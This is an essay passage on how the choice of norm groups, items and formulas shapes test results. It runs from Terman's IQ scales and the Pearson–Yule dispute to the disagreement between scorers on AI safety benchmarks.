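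Terman listed five kinds of evidence that the gap between social classes was mainly inborn. Three were teachers' rankings of the children's intelligence, the children's progress through the grades and the quality of their schoolwork. A comfortable home could improve all three, and the rankings came from the same teachers whose judgement he rejected when it conflicted with the test. The fourth, a comparison of older and younger children, was better evidence. He presumably reasoned that if homes caused the gap, it would widen as children grew up. But a gap that opened before school and then stayed the same would look just like an inherited one. The fifth was that bright and dull children turn up in the same family, which shows that siblings differ but does little to explain why classes do.

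Terman had far less evidence for his claims about race. His main statement on the subject follows case studies of two brothers from a Portuguese family, with IQs of 77 and 78, whom he expected to become reliable labourers. He wrote that the brothers' level of intelligence was "very, very common" among Mexican and "Spanish-Indian" families and among black Americans, and predicted that experiments would reveal racial differences that no education could remove. In his notes on the brothers, he did not mention what language the family spoke at home, although the scale included a vocabulary test at every second year from age eight. He recommended separate classes for such children and regretted that society could not yet be persuaded to stop them from having children.

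### How choosing items can remove a difference

Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill published a new version in 1937, with two parallel sets of questions. According to a contemporary review of *Measuring Intelligence*, the book that introduced it, the new version followed ten years of further research and had a much larger and more representative norm group. The group was still entirely white and American-born.

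This time the authors did remove some of the differences between the sexes. They dropped a few trial items that had especially large gaps, because they thought these items were probably unfair, and relied on boys' and girls' advantages on the remaining items to cancel out. Testers in Britain who were preparing a test for Scottish schoolchildren similarly rejected a cube-counting task, partly because boys did much better at it than girls.

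Replacing a single item can remove a difference between two groups' average scores. Suppose that girls do 10 percentage points better than boys on six items out of ten, and 10 points worse on the other four. Girls will then average 0.2 items more than boys. If the tester replaces one of the six with an item that favours boys by 10 points, the averages become equal, and neither version of the test is obviously the correct one.

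Testers' choices are not the only reason the sexes score equally. Grégoire (2024), in *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls*, accepts that Terman and David Wechsler, who created another widely used family of tests, both set aside tasks they considered unfair to one sex, but he considers the effect marginal. Seven of the eleven parts of Wechsler's first scale came from the US Army's tests for recruits, and there is no sign that the Army cared about fairness to women. In the French versions of Wechsler's test for children, boys led by about a fifth of a standard deviation in 1981, and from 2005 there was no significant gap. Grégoire helped to develop several of these tests, so he is not a neutral judge, but the Army origin of the items still supports his view. His figures also show that the mix of tasks still matters. Girls in the 2016 version led by about 0.3 standard deviations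 on tasks of mental speed, so a test with more of those tasks would favour them.

Testers now have a more systematic method, which is to look for items that men and women of equal ability have different chances of getting right. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* applies this method to a postgraduate admission test in Saudi Arabia. Before the researchers deleted such items, women did significantly better on the verbal part and men on the quantitative part. Afterwards, only the women's verbal lead was still significant, and it was tiny. However, the method usually matches people by their total scores, so it cannot detect a disadvantage that affects the whole test.

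Terman and Merrill made no similar adjustment for class, and the children of professionals still averaged about 20 IQ points more than the children of unskilled labourers. A fair argument for leaving that gap in is that schools used the test to predict schoolwork, at which boys and girls did about equally well and poor children did worse. Removing every item on which poor children did worse would probably have made the predictions less accurate. This argument supports using the test to predict how well a child will cope with school as it is, but it doesn't support the claim that the gap is inborn.

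### The Army tests and the average American

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, a committee of psychologists led by Robert Yerkes wrote intelligence tests that the Army could give to groups of recruits. Terman and Goddard were members. *Neutral Encoding*, Chowdhury's essay on bias in evaluation, puts the number of recruits tested at 1.75 million. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which used pictures and diagrams.

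Some of the questions required knowledge of American life. One Alpha item asked whether Crisco, a cooking fat, was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. Another asked what Christy Mathewson, a baseball player, was famous for. Beta avoided English but had similar problems. It included drawings with something missing, such as a tennis court without a net and a phonograph without its horn. A farm worker who had recently arrived from Sicily might reason well but never have seen a tennis court or a phonograph.

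The psychologists used the Stanford-Binet to convert the scores into mental ages, and reported that white recruits averaged about 13. Terman had set the mental age of an average adult at 16. Dividing 13 by 16 gives the average white recruit an IQ of 81, which Terman classed as dullness. If "moron" meant any adult with a mental age below 13, nearly half of the white recruits counted as morons.

Lothrop Stoddard, a popular writer on race, told readers that the average American adult had a mental age of only about 14. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked this conclusion in *The New Republic* in the autumn of 1922. He answered that "the average adult intelligence cannot be less than the average adult intelligence", and compared Stoddard's claim to saying that the average mile was three quarters of a mile long.

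The source of the 16 makes Lippmann's objection clearer. Terman had based the part of his scale above age 14 on 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students. His chart of "normal adults" included only 62 people, the businessmen and 32 of the older pupils. These groups were a poor sample of adults in the United States. When a much larger group of recruits averaged 13 on a scale that was supposed to give 16, the obvious inference was that the scale was wrong.

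Terman replied in the same magazine that December, mostly with sarcasm. He compared Lippmann to William Jennings Bryan, the politician who campaigned against teaching evolution, and saw no point in debating with Lippmann whether intelligence tests were valid.

A better defence is that the norm group for a mental age of 13 consisted of children, so the average adult could match them, just as the average adult might be no better at spelling than a 13-year-old who practises every week. But if scores stop rising at about 13, then 13 is the normal adult level and the average recruit has an IQ of 100, which is no cause for alarm. The recruits had also grown up in an earlier period than Terman's schoolchildren, and many had left school young, which could explain part of the difference. Terman and Merrill moved some way towards Lippmann's position in 1937, when they lowered the age by which they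 divided adults' scores from 16 to 15.

### Brigham's conclusions and his retraction

Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, used the Army's results to compare immigrants in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He found that foreign-born recruits scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States. Those who had arrived more than twenty years earlier scored about as well as men born there, and the most recent arrivals scored much lower.

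One would expect this pattern if the tests rewarded knowledge of English and American life. Brigham instead argued that newer immigrants were less intelligent than earlier ones. Earlier arrivals had come largely from northern and western Europe, and later ones more often from the south and east. He divided Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races, ranked the Nordics highest, and warned that immigration was lowering the nation's intelligence. Congress restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924.

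The overall trend was consistent with both explanations, because men who had arrived earlier also tended to come from different countries than recent arrivals. Comparing men from the same country who had arrived at different times would have been more informative. If Italians who had arrived fifteen years earlier did much better than Italians who had arrived two years earlier, race could not explain the difference.

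In 1930 Brigham published an article in *Psychological Review* withdrawing the conclusions he had drawn from the recruits' scores in 1923. He now thought the Army psychologists had been wrong to add together the results of tests that measured different things. He also argued that existing tests could not be used to compare national or racial groups when some of the people tested had grown up speaking another language. He described his own book as "without foundation".

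### Can a human test measure a machine?

Brigham's point about language is an example of what psychologists now call a failure of measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two people with the same amount of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever groups they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write a person's score on item *i* as

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

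Here *ξ* is the trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly the trait affects the answer, *αᵢ* is a starting level for the item, and *εᵢ* is everything else, including luck. For the picture of the tennis court, *αᵢ* would be lower for men who had never seen tennis, so they would score lower than other recruits of the same intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues argue that developers make this mistake in an extreme form when they give AI systems intelligence tests, school exams and personality questionnaires written for people. Their best example is the personality questionnaire, which usually pairs statements such as "I am talkative" with opposites such as "I am quiet" and reverses the scores for the second kind. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. People's averages on one standard questionnaire run from about 2.9 to 3.7, so a model that gives every statement the same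 answer can appear to have a normal human personality.

The objection is weaker when nobody draws a conclusion about a trait. If a model answers 90% of the questions in a law exam correctly, it can answer questions of that kind, which is useful to know for a firm that needs them answered. The problem is assuming that the model also has whatever else a person needs to pass the exam, such as the ability to notice that a client has left out an important fact. These abilities tend to go together in people, but somebody has to check whether they do in a machine.

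### Who supplies the human baseline

A human baseline is the result people get on a benchmark, which evaluators compare with the results of AI models. The people tested are the norm group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers often choose whoever is easiest to find, such as graduate students, their own collaborators or workers recruited online. The samples tend to be small, and evaluators do not always give people and models the same questions.

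The choice of comparison group can change whether a model counts as "human level". GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions on which, according to Romero and colleagues, experts in the relevant field average about 70%. A model that scores 60% is therefore below human level when compared with physicists answering physics questions, but far above it when compared with adults in general, most of whom would do little better than guess. Both comparisons are legitimate. An employer considering replacing a physicist needs the first, while someone who wants to know what a model could add to an ordinary person's abilities needs the second.

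Romero and colleagues tried to replace these scattered norm groups with a single one, the population of the world. No one has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so they estimated the results. They took text-only questions with known success rates from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR. They then gave a language model each question, its answer, its success rate, and descriptions of the people tested and of the world's population. They asked the model to predict the success rate for the world, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

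Romero and colleagues then converted the predictions into levels of difficulty. If a share *p* of the world's people would answer a question correctly, its level is −log(*p*) to some base *B*. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They compared these levels with a language model's difficulty ratings for the same questions on 18 scales, and found that no single base fit them all. On the scale for volume, which concerns how much material a task involves, each step up cut the share of people who would succeed by a factor of about 32. For knowledge the factor was about 5, and for comprehension it was close to 1, so questions rated as harder were barely harder for people. A model at level 3 on two of these scales might therefore be exceptional compared with people on one and ordinary on the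 other.

How far to trust this depends on how accurate the predictions are. The researchers tested them by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking for the results of everyone who took the test. On the ICAR puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that the whole group did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the models seem to have made the estimates worse. Their predictions correlated with the true results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83.

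The world's population is much more varied than the participants in TIMSS, and there are no true results to check the final estimates against. The paper acknowledges that language models have Western biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance. It is also slightly odd to use AI systems to estimate the human standard by which people will judge AI systems. The finding that the scales are not comparable is probably more reliable than any of the individual factors. Even so, the paper improves on treating forty graduate students as the human standard, because it specifies which humans it means and tests part of its method.

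For moral and political questions, there may be no sensible average to aim for. Chowdhury gives the example of Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, most of them in the United States. Delphi rated telling a Christian that God does not exist as acceptable, but telling a Muslim the same thing as wrong. A benchmark marked against the same people's judgements would count those answers as correct. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, instead compares a model's answers with the spread of answers to the World Values Survey in each country. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model she tested was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. Whether the model looked normal would therefore depend on which of those countries an evaluator picked as the norm group.

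### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Benchmark designers often try their questions on existing models and discard those the models answer correctly. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions released in 2025, contributors had to submit questions that leading models could not answer. The leading models of the time scored below 10%, and the designers said that the low scores were partly a result of this selection. Later models have scored far higher.

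Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A designer keeps only the 400 questions that A got wrong. On this benchmark A scores 0% and B scores about 60%, although they are equally good. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so B's advantage would usually be smaller, but A would still be at a disadvantage because the designer used it to choose the questions.

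The same thing can happen when a model is compared with people. If people and the model each get 80% of 1,000 questions right, again independently, people will get about 160 questions right that the model gets wrong. On a benchmark made from those 160, people would score 100% and the model would score zero. This designer would keep the items with the largest gap between people and the model, whereas Terman and Merrill dropped the items with the largest gaps between boys and girls. In both cases the gap on the finished test depends on the designer's rule, so it is poor evidence of how large the gap is in general.

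There are still good reasons to filter. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help tell them apart, and running thousands of such questions costs money. Terman, too, rejected items that bright and dull children passed equally often. Hard questions also make progress easier to see. If the next generation of models rises from 5% to 50% on questions that all of the previous generation failed, the models have probably improved, though a little of the rise will be luck, because a model that failed a question once may pass it on a second attempt. The filtered score is useful for comparing new models that weren't used in the filtering, but it is misleading as an estimate of how often models fail.

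Safety tests raise the same problem when designers select prompts with a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how abusive or offensive text is. For example, a classifier might flag 1,000 of 100,000 messages from real users, and a model might give a harmful reply to 5% of the flagged messages and 0.1% of the rest.

| Messages | Number | Harmful replies | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
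| Not flagged | 99,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| All | 100,000 | 149 | 0.15% |

A benchmark made only from flagged messages would show a failure rate of 5%, more than thirty times the rate that users experience, and would miss two thirds of the harmful replies. The missed replies might include answers to polite requests for dangerous advice, which the classifier doesn't flag because they contain no offensive words. If the designer uses the same classifier to mark the replies, a politely worded harmful answer could be missed even when the request is in the benchmark. And if the classifier tends to mistake a particular dialect for abuse, the benchmark will contain too many messages from people who speak it.

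Filtering is nevertheless easier to justify here than for exam questions. An evaluator would have to read about 34,000 replies to a random sample of these messages to find 50 harmful ones, but only 1,000 replies to the flagged messages. A developer who wants to find and fix failures should start with the flagged messages. The developer could then add a random sample of the unflagged messages and publish how many messages the classifier rejected, so that readers could estimate the overall rate.

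## Choosing the formula: the Pearson–Yule dispute and the scoring of AI safety tests

Once a tester has chosen the questions and the people, there is usually more than one way to turn the results into a number. Karl Pearson and his former student George Udny Yule fell out over the simplest version of this problem, a table of four counts. They agreed on the counts but disagreed about which formula to apply, and the association ranged from weak to strong depending on the formula.

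### Three answers from one smallpox table

In 1900 Pearson published a table of 2,081 smallpox patients from the London epidemic of 1893.

| | Recovered | Died | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccinated | 1,562 | 42 | 1,604 |
| Unvaccinated | 383 | 94 | 477 |
| Total | 1,945 | 136 | 2,081 |

The recovery rate was 97.4% among vaccinated patients and 80.3% among the others. Of the vaccinated patients, *a* = 1,562 recovered and *b* = 42 did not; of the others, *c* = 383 recovered and *d* = 94 did not. If vaccination and recovery were unrelated, *ad* would equal *bc*, apart from chance variation, but *ad* is 146,828 and *bc* is 16,086.

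Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated after writing 1 for "vaccinated" and "recovered" and 0 for "unvaccinated" and "died":

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] = 130,742 / 449,874 = 0.29

Yule had proposed a different coefficient in 1900, and called it *Q* after Quetelet:

*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*) = 130,742 / 162,914 = 0.80

*Q* depends only on the odds of recovery. About 37 patients recovered for every death among the vaccinated, and about 4 for every death among the unvaccinated. The first odds are 9.1 times the second, so *Q* is (9.1 − 1) / (9.1 + 1).

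Pearson's own coefficient, the tetrachoric correlation, requires more assumptions. It assumes that attacks of smallpox vary continuously in severity, and that patients vary continuously in how little protection they have. It also assumes that these two hidden quantities, *x* for lack of protection and *y* for severity, follow a joint normal distribution, which is shaped like a hill instead of a bell curve. Patients beyond a certain point on *x* count as unvaccinated, and patients beyond a certain point on *y* die. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between *x* and *y* that would produce the four counts. *Tetrachoric Correlations and the Pearson Package* (de Leeuw, 2009) sets out the calculation in modern notation. It has three steps, in which Φ(*h*) stands for the share of a normal curve that lies below *h*.

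1. Find the cut-off for vaccination. Φ(*h*) = 1,604 / 2,081 = 0.771, so *h* = 0.74.
2. Find the cut-off for death. Φ(*k*) = 1,945 / 2,081 = 0.935, so *k* = 1.51.
3. Find the correlation *ρ* that puts the right share of patients below both cut-offs: Φ(*h*, *k*, *ρ*) = 1,562 / 2,081 = 0.751.

With *ρ* = 0, the model predicts 1,499 vaccinated survivors. The actual number was 1,562, which the model matches when *ρ* is about 0.6.

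Pearson knew how far apart the three numbers were. In his 1912 paper *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates*, he printed all three in one row of a results table, along with a fourth coefficient he had just invented, which came to 0.67.

### What each coefficient assumes

| Coefficient | Smallpox table | Main assumption | When it equals 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi | 0.29 | Each attribute is simply present or absent, like a 1 or a 0 | Only if *b* and *c* are both zero |
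| *Q* | 0.80 | Only the ratio of the odds matters, not how common vaccination or death is | If either *b* or *c* is zero |
| Tetrachoric | 0.6 | Both attributes are cut-offs on hidden, jointly normal scales | If either *b* or *c* is zero |

The last column explains much of the gap between phi and the other two coefficients. There were 477 unvaccinated patients and only 136 deaths, so even if every death had been among the unvaccinated, 341 unvaccinated patients would have survived. In that case phi would have been only 0.48, while *Q* and the tetrachoric would both have been 1.

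Each convention can produce silly results. Suppose a doctor treats 500 patients, all of whom recover, and leaves another 500 untreated, one of whom dies. *Q* and the tetrachoric are both 1 because of a single death, while phi is 0.03. But a vaccine that prevented every death in a mild epidemic would have a low phi because most unvaccinated people recovered anyway.

Yule had a practical reason for preferring *Q*. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, Yule (1912) imagined a hospital giving a new remedy to a few patients at first, then to a growing share of them. If 90% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover, *Q* is 0.71 however many patients the hospital treats. Phi is 0.19 when it treats a tenth of them, 0.35 when it treats half and 0.27 when it treats nine tenths, although the remedy works equally well throughout. The tetrachoric coefficient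 also rises and falls. Yule thought any intelligent person would find this puzzling, and for judging a remedy he was surely right.

### The exchange of 1912–13

David Heron, who worked in Pearson's laboratory, started the public quarrel in 1911 with an article on the dangers of formulas like Yule's. He classed phi as a method that could never give correct results. Yule answered in a long paper that he read to the Royal Statistical Society in April 1912. He pointed out that Pearson's own work on Mendelian inheritance had relied on phi without anyone noticing.

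Yule's best-known objection was to assuming hidden scales behind the categories. People who have died of smallpox, he wrote, are "all equally dead", and people who have not been vaccinated are all equally unvaccinated. In such cases he thought the tetrachoric measured only "a hypothetical correlation between supposititious variables". One also cannot tell from four counts whether the hidden scales are normally distributed, because some value of *ρ* will exactly fit any table without a zero.

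Yule had allowed in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* that some two-way classes, such as sanity and insanity, might shade into each other. For such cases he had a better argument, based on testing Pearson's assumption on data with more than two classes. Pearson had sorted eye colours into eight shades, then divided them into light and dark to find the correlation between fathers and sons. If the colours came from a joint normal distribution, it should not matter much where he divided them. Yule tried 16 combinations of dividing lines on the same 1,000 pairs and got correlations from 0.27 to 0.58. Pearson had published 0.55, near the top of that range.

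Pearson had found a similar problem himself in 1900, when he divided fathers' and sons' heights at different points and got results that varied more than chance would explain. He wrote that this showed the weakness of assuming normality without qualification. Yule complained that Pearson seemed to have forgotten the warning within weeks.

Pearson and Heron replied in 1913 with almost 200 pages. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) quotes their prediction that Yule's views would do "irreparable damage" to statistics. Pearson and Heron argued that death and recovery were a rough measure of how severe an attack was, and that immunity from vaccination came in degrees. They also asked whether Yule thought of death as recovery plus one unit.

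This argument has some merit. A vaccination twenty years ago may protect less than one last year, and a patient who barely survives has more in common with one who dies than with one who recovers within a week. But a public health officer deciding whether to vaccinate a town wants to know about deaths. Replacing deaths with a hidden scale of severity changes the question and adds an assumption that the officer cannot check. A hidden scale is much more plausible for eye colour, but Yule's test showed that the particular scale Pearson assumed did not fit the data.

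### Why Pearson wanted a number comparable with height

Pearson wanted to compare traits he could measure with a ruler to traits he could only sort into classes, and neither phi nor *Q* allows this comparison. An example he gave in 1912 shows why. He constructed 1,000 cases from a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.50, about the figure for brothers' heights, and divided each variable in two.

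| | *A* | Not *A* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *B* | 629 | 184 |
| Not *B* | 80 | 107 |

Phi for this table is 0.30 and *Q* is 0.64, but the tetrachoric coefficient recovers the original 0.50. If a researcher measured one trait in inches and another as "high" or "low", using phi for the second would make it look less hereditary simply because the measurement was cruder. Using *Q* would make it look more hereditary. The tetrachoric coefficient solves this problem where the normal assumption holds.

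Mental traits were the important case. Pearson asked schoolteachers to grade their pupils, including many pairs of siblings, on intelligence, temper and other qualities. The grades for intelligence ran from "quick intelligent" down to "very dull". The data for one of his investigations of schoolchildren took five years to collect and two more to prepare for analysis, according to Magnello's *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* (1999). In a 1903 lecture, Pearson reported that the correlation between siblings was about 0.5 for both physical measurements and teachers' ratings. He concluded that mental and moral qualities are inherited in the same way as physical ones, and just as strongly.

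The conclusion does not follow, even if every coefficient is right. As with Pearson's figures for parents and children, some of the resemblance could come from a shared home. Some could also come from teachers' expectations, which affect ratings of intelligence but not measurements of height. A teacher who has taught a clever older brother may expect the younger one to be clever, and one who thinks badly of a family may mark down all its children. A correlation of 0.5 for height could therefore come almost entirely from heredity, while the same correlation for rated intelligence could come partly from heredity, partly from the home and partly from teachers' expectations. Putting the two correlations on the same scale makes it possible to compare them but adds no information about their causes.

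Pearson tried to deal with the environment separately. In a 1910 lecture that Magnello describes, he compared correlations between siblings with correlations between children's condition and their surroundings. The sibling correlations, for physical traits such as height and eye colour, ranged from 0.43 to 0.65. The environmental correlations, which included those of a child's weight with the father's wages and with the mother's employment, ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. Pearson declared that the environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity.

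Magnello, who generally defends Pearson, thinks he relied too heavily on his statistics here and suggests that the way he constructed the variables may have produced the low correlations. The comparison was also uneven, because a father's wage is one crude indicator of a home, whereas the correlation between siblings reflects everything they share, including their home.

### Did eugenics favour the tetrachoric?

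In his thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that social factors fundamentally affected the statistics of the period. He suggests that different social interests helped to start the dispute between Pearson and Yule and keep it going. Pearson's group needed to measure the inheritance of qualities such as intelligence, which they could record only in classes, and compare it with the inheritance of height. The tetrachoric coefficient let them do so. Yule was not campaigning for eugenics and had no such need, so he had less reason to accept an assumption he could not test.

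Magnello objects that the tetrachoric correlation was never a general-purpose tool of the Eugenics Laboratory. It applies only when the variables underlying both measurements are continuous, normally distributed and linearly related, and she says that many of the variables Pearson studied would not have met these conditions. The laboratory used at least three other kinds of correlation, including phi, and did most of its work with family pedigrees and death rates. Pearson also thought the tetrachoric correlation was unsuitable for Mendelian traits, which come in distinct types.

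Her evidence about the laboratory's routine suggests that its work did not depend on this one formula. But her conditions describe when a statistician should use the tetrachoric, and Pearson did not always follow them. She gives "vaccinated" and "not vaccinated" as an example of a true two-way division that calls for phi, yet Pearson applied the tetrachoric to that division in 1900, and he and Heron were still defending this use in 1913.

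The dates complicate MacKenzie's explanation too. Pearson published the tetrachoric coefficient in 1900, several years before he took over the Eugenics Laboratory, and one of his first uses for it was the coat colour of horses. Someone interested only in evolution would also have wanted to compare coat colour with height. But Pearson already supported eugenics at the time. Most likely, he needed such a coefficient to study heredity, and eugenics made it seem most urgent to apply it to mental traits, where the assumption was hardest to check. This history doesn't settle whether the tetrachoric was a good measure, but Yule's 16 correlations for eye colour are evidence on that question, regardless of either man's politics.

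### Can one coefficient replace another?

Ekström argues that the two sides disagreed about much less than they thought. He proves that for fixed row and column totals, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one value of the tetrachoric, and the two rise together. Both are zero when the attributes are independent, and they always have the same sign. He concludes that the choice between them is in principle a matter of preference and does not substantially change a researcher's conclusions.

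For a single table this is mostly right. Anyone who has the totals can convert 0.29 into 0.6 and back, and both numbers support the claim that vaccination and recovery went together. Similarly, in Pearson's data on 2,054 schoolboys, phi, *Q* and the tetrachoric correlation for intelligence and self-consciousness were 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, and nobody would draw different conclusions from them.

But Pearson and Yule both wanted to compare tables, and the totals then differ. Ekström also prints Pearson's data on diphtheria. Of 462 patients who received antitoxin, 319 recovered, and of 466 who did not, 177 recovered. Phi is 0.31, slightly higher than the 0.29 for smallpox. The tetrachoric is 0.47, well below the 0.6 for smallpox. A reader can convert each phi correctly and still not know which treatment had the closer association with recovery, because the two coefficients put them in opposite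 orders. (The difference between the phis is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the tetrachorics is much larger.)

Yule compared smallpox outbreaks in three places and calculated *Q* and phi for each. The last column shows the results of Pearson's method on the same counts.

| Place | Vaccinated who recovered | Unvaccinated who recovered | *Q* | Phi | Tetrachoric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
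| Sheffield | 95.2% | 50.4% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Leicester | 99.0% | 88.0% | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Homerton and Fulham | 92.2% | 56.4% | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

All three coefficients put Sheffield first. *Q* puts Leicester second, while phi and the tetrachoric put it last. Leicester had a mild epidemic and many unvaccinated patients. Its vaccinated patients had much better odds of recovery than its unvaccinated patients, but 88% of the unvaccinated recovered, so the recovery rate among the vaccinated could be at most 12 percentage points higher.

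Researchers can use *Q* or the odds to measure how well the vaccine worked, regardless of how severe the outbreak was or how many people the authorities had vaccinated. To estimate how many of these patients' lives vaccination might have saved, they need the difference in recovery rates, which was 45 points in Sheffield and 11 in Leicester. The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison, so researchers can't choose it by using a formula that converts phi into the tetrachoric.

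### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

AI safety benchmarks raise a similar problem at an earlier stage. Pearson and Yule could count deaths, but the scorer of a safety benchmark has to decide which of a model's replies are unsafe before anyone can calculate a rate.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much this decision matters. They took five well-known benchmarks that might be expected to measure much the same thing, since all five draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They then separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer and tried all 25 combinations.

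They ran this on 13 open models, which anyone can download. Four were standard models trained to follow instructions. Three were "abliterated", or altered to stop them refusing requests. The other six were popular versions that people had trained further, some for specialist fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same reply, so differences in the model's replies cannot explain disagreements between scorers.

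The prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, produced the widest range. In each case the judge was a language model.

| Scorer | Judge | What makes a reply unsafe | Unsafe rate on the same replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It answers the question to some extent | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 0.45 |
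| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | It contains specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

A developer could thus report, from the same replies, that its models responded unsafely to 97% of these prompts or to 12%, depending on the scorer. The 97% is not very informative, because the ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly every reply to the other benchmarks' prompts unsafe. It barely distinguished between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their comparisons between them. Without that scorer, the highest rate is still nearly four times the lowest.

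In the middle three rows, GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies under three sets of instructions, and the rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.45. A better judge model would not necessarily remove that difference, because the instructions set different criteria. For example, a reply that explains in general terms how criminals use stolen data may raise an ethical concern without containing any detail that would help a criminal, so two judges following different instructions could score it differently and both be correct.

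Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the effect of changing the scorer with the effect of changing the prompts. The unsafe rates had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scorer changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. This suggests that the scorer matters more, but the evidence is not conclusive. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gave a borderline result (*p* = 0.05). It is safer to conclude that the scorer matters about as much as the prompts, if not more, so a benchmark description that lists the questions but leaves the scorer to an appendix understates the scorer's importance.

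The unsafe rate from JailbreakBench's scorer varied less across the different sets of prompts than the rate from StrongREJECT's, with an average standard deviation of 0.056 compared with 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict requirement for specific harmful details. They may be right, but low variation is a poor guide to accuracy. The unsafe rate can't vary much if a scorer labels few replies unsafe, and it wouldn't vary at all if the scorer labeled every reply safe.

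Scorers disagreed most about replies to HarmEval's prompts, with an average standard deviation of 0.197. HarmEval's designers picked prompts that a toxicity classifier rated as highly toxic, while the designers of the other sets put more effort into finding questions with a clear harmful answer. A plausible explanation for the greater disagreement is that offensive wording does not determine what would count as a harmful answer, but with only five sets of prompts there could be other explanations.

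### Which models change places

If one scorer were simply stricter than another, the unsafe rates would differ but the models would stay in the same order, so a buyer choosing between two models could use either scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore ranked the 13 models from least safe (1) to safest (13) under each combination of prompts and scorer.

| Model | Type | Range of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
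| Gemma-2-9B | Standard | 11 to 13 |
| Two of the abliterated models | Refusals removed | 1 to 4 |
| Meditron3 | Specialist (medicine) | 6 positions |
| Llama-Finance-8B | Specialist (finance) | 6 positions |
| WiroAI-Finance | Specialist (finance) | 9 positions |

The models at the top and bottom of the rankings hardly moved. Any of these benchmarks would show the obvious result that a model altered to stop it refusing requests is less safe than Gemma. The rankings were unstable in the middle, where a bank choosing between two finance models would most want help. Like Leicester's place among the smallpox outbreaks, the positions of the models that moved most depended on what the person ranking them cared about.

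Ranks also exaggerate small differences. If five models have unsafe rates between 0.30 and 0.33, a trivial change can move one of them four places. A jump of nine positions out of thirteen probably reflects a larger difference, but a buyer should look at the rates as well as the ranks.

### Agreement about fraud, disagreement about privacy

The disagreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Under this method, different tests' results for the same trait should agree, and they should agree more closely than one test's results for different traits. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the tests. For each category, they calculated how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models, then compared this with how well the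 category's ranking agreed with the rankings for other categories on the same benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
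| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first four categories passed, three of them by less than 0.01. Margins that small are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure fraud or physical harm in particular. A model that gives in to requests for fraud usually gives in to other requests too, so the benchmarks may mostly measure a general willingness to comply. Malware and illegal activity failed by similarly small margins, so treating them very differently from the four that passed would be a mistake.

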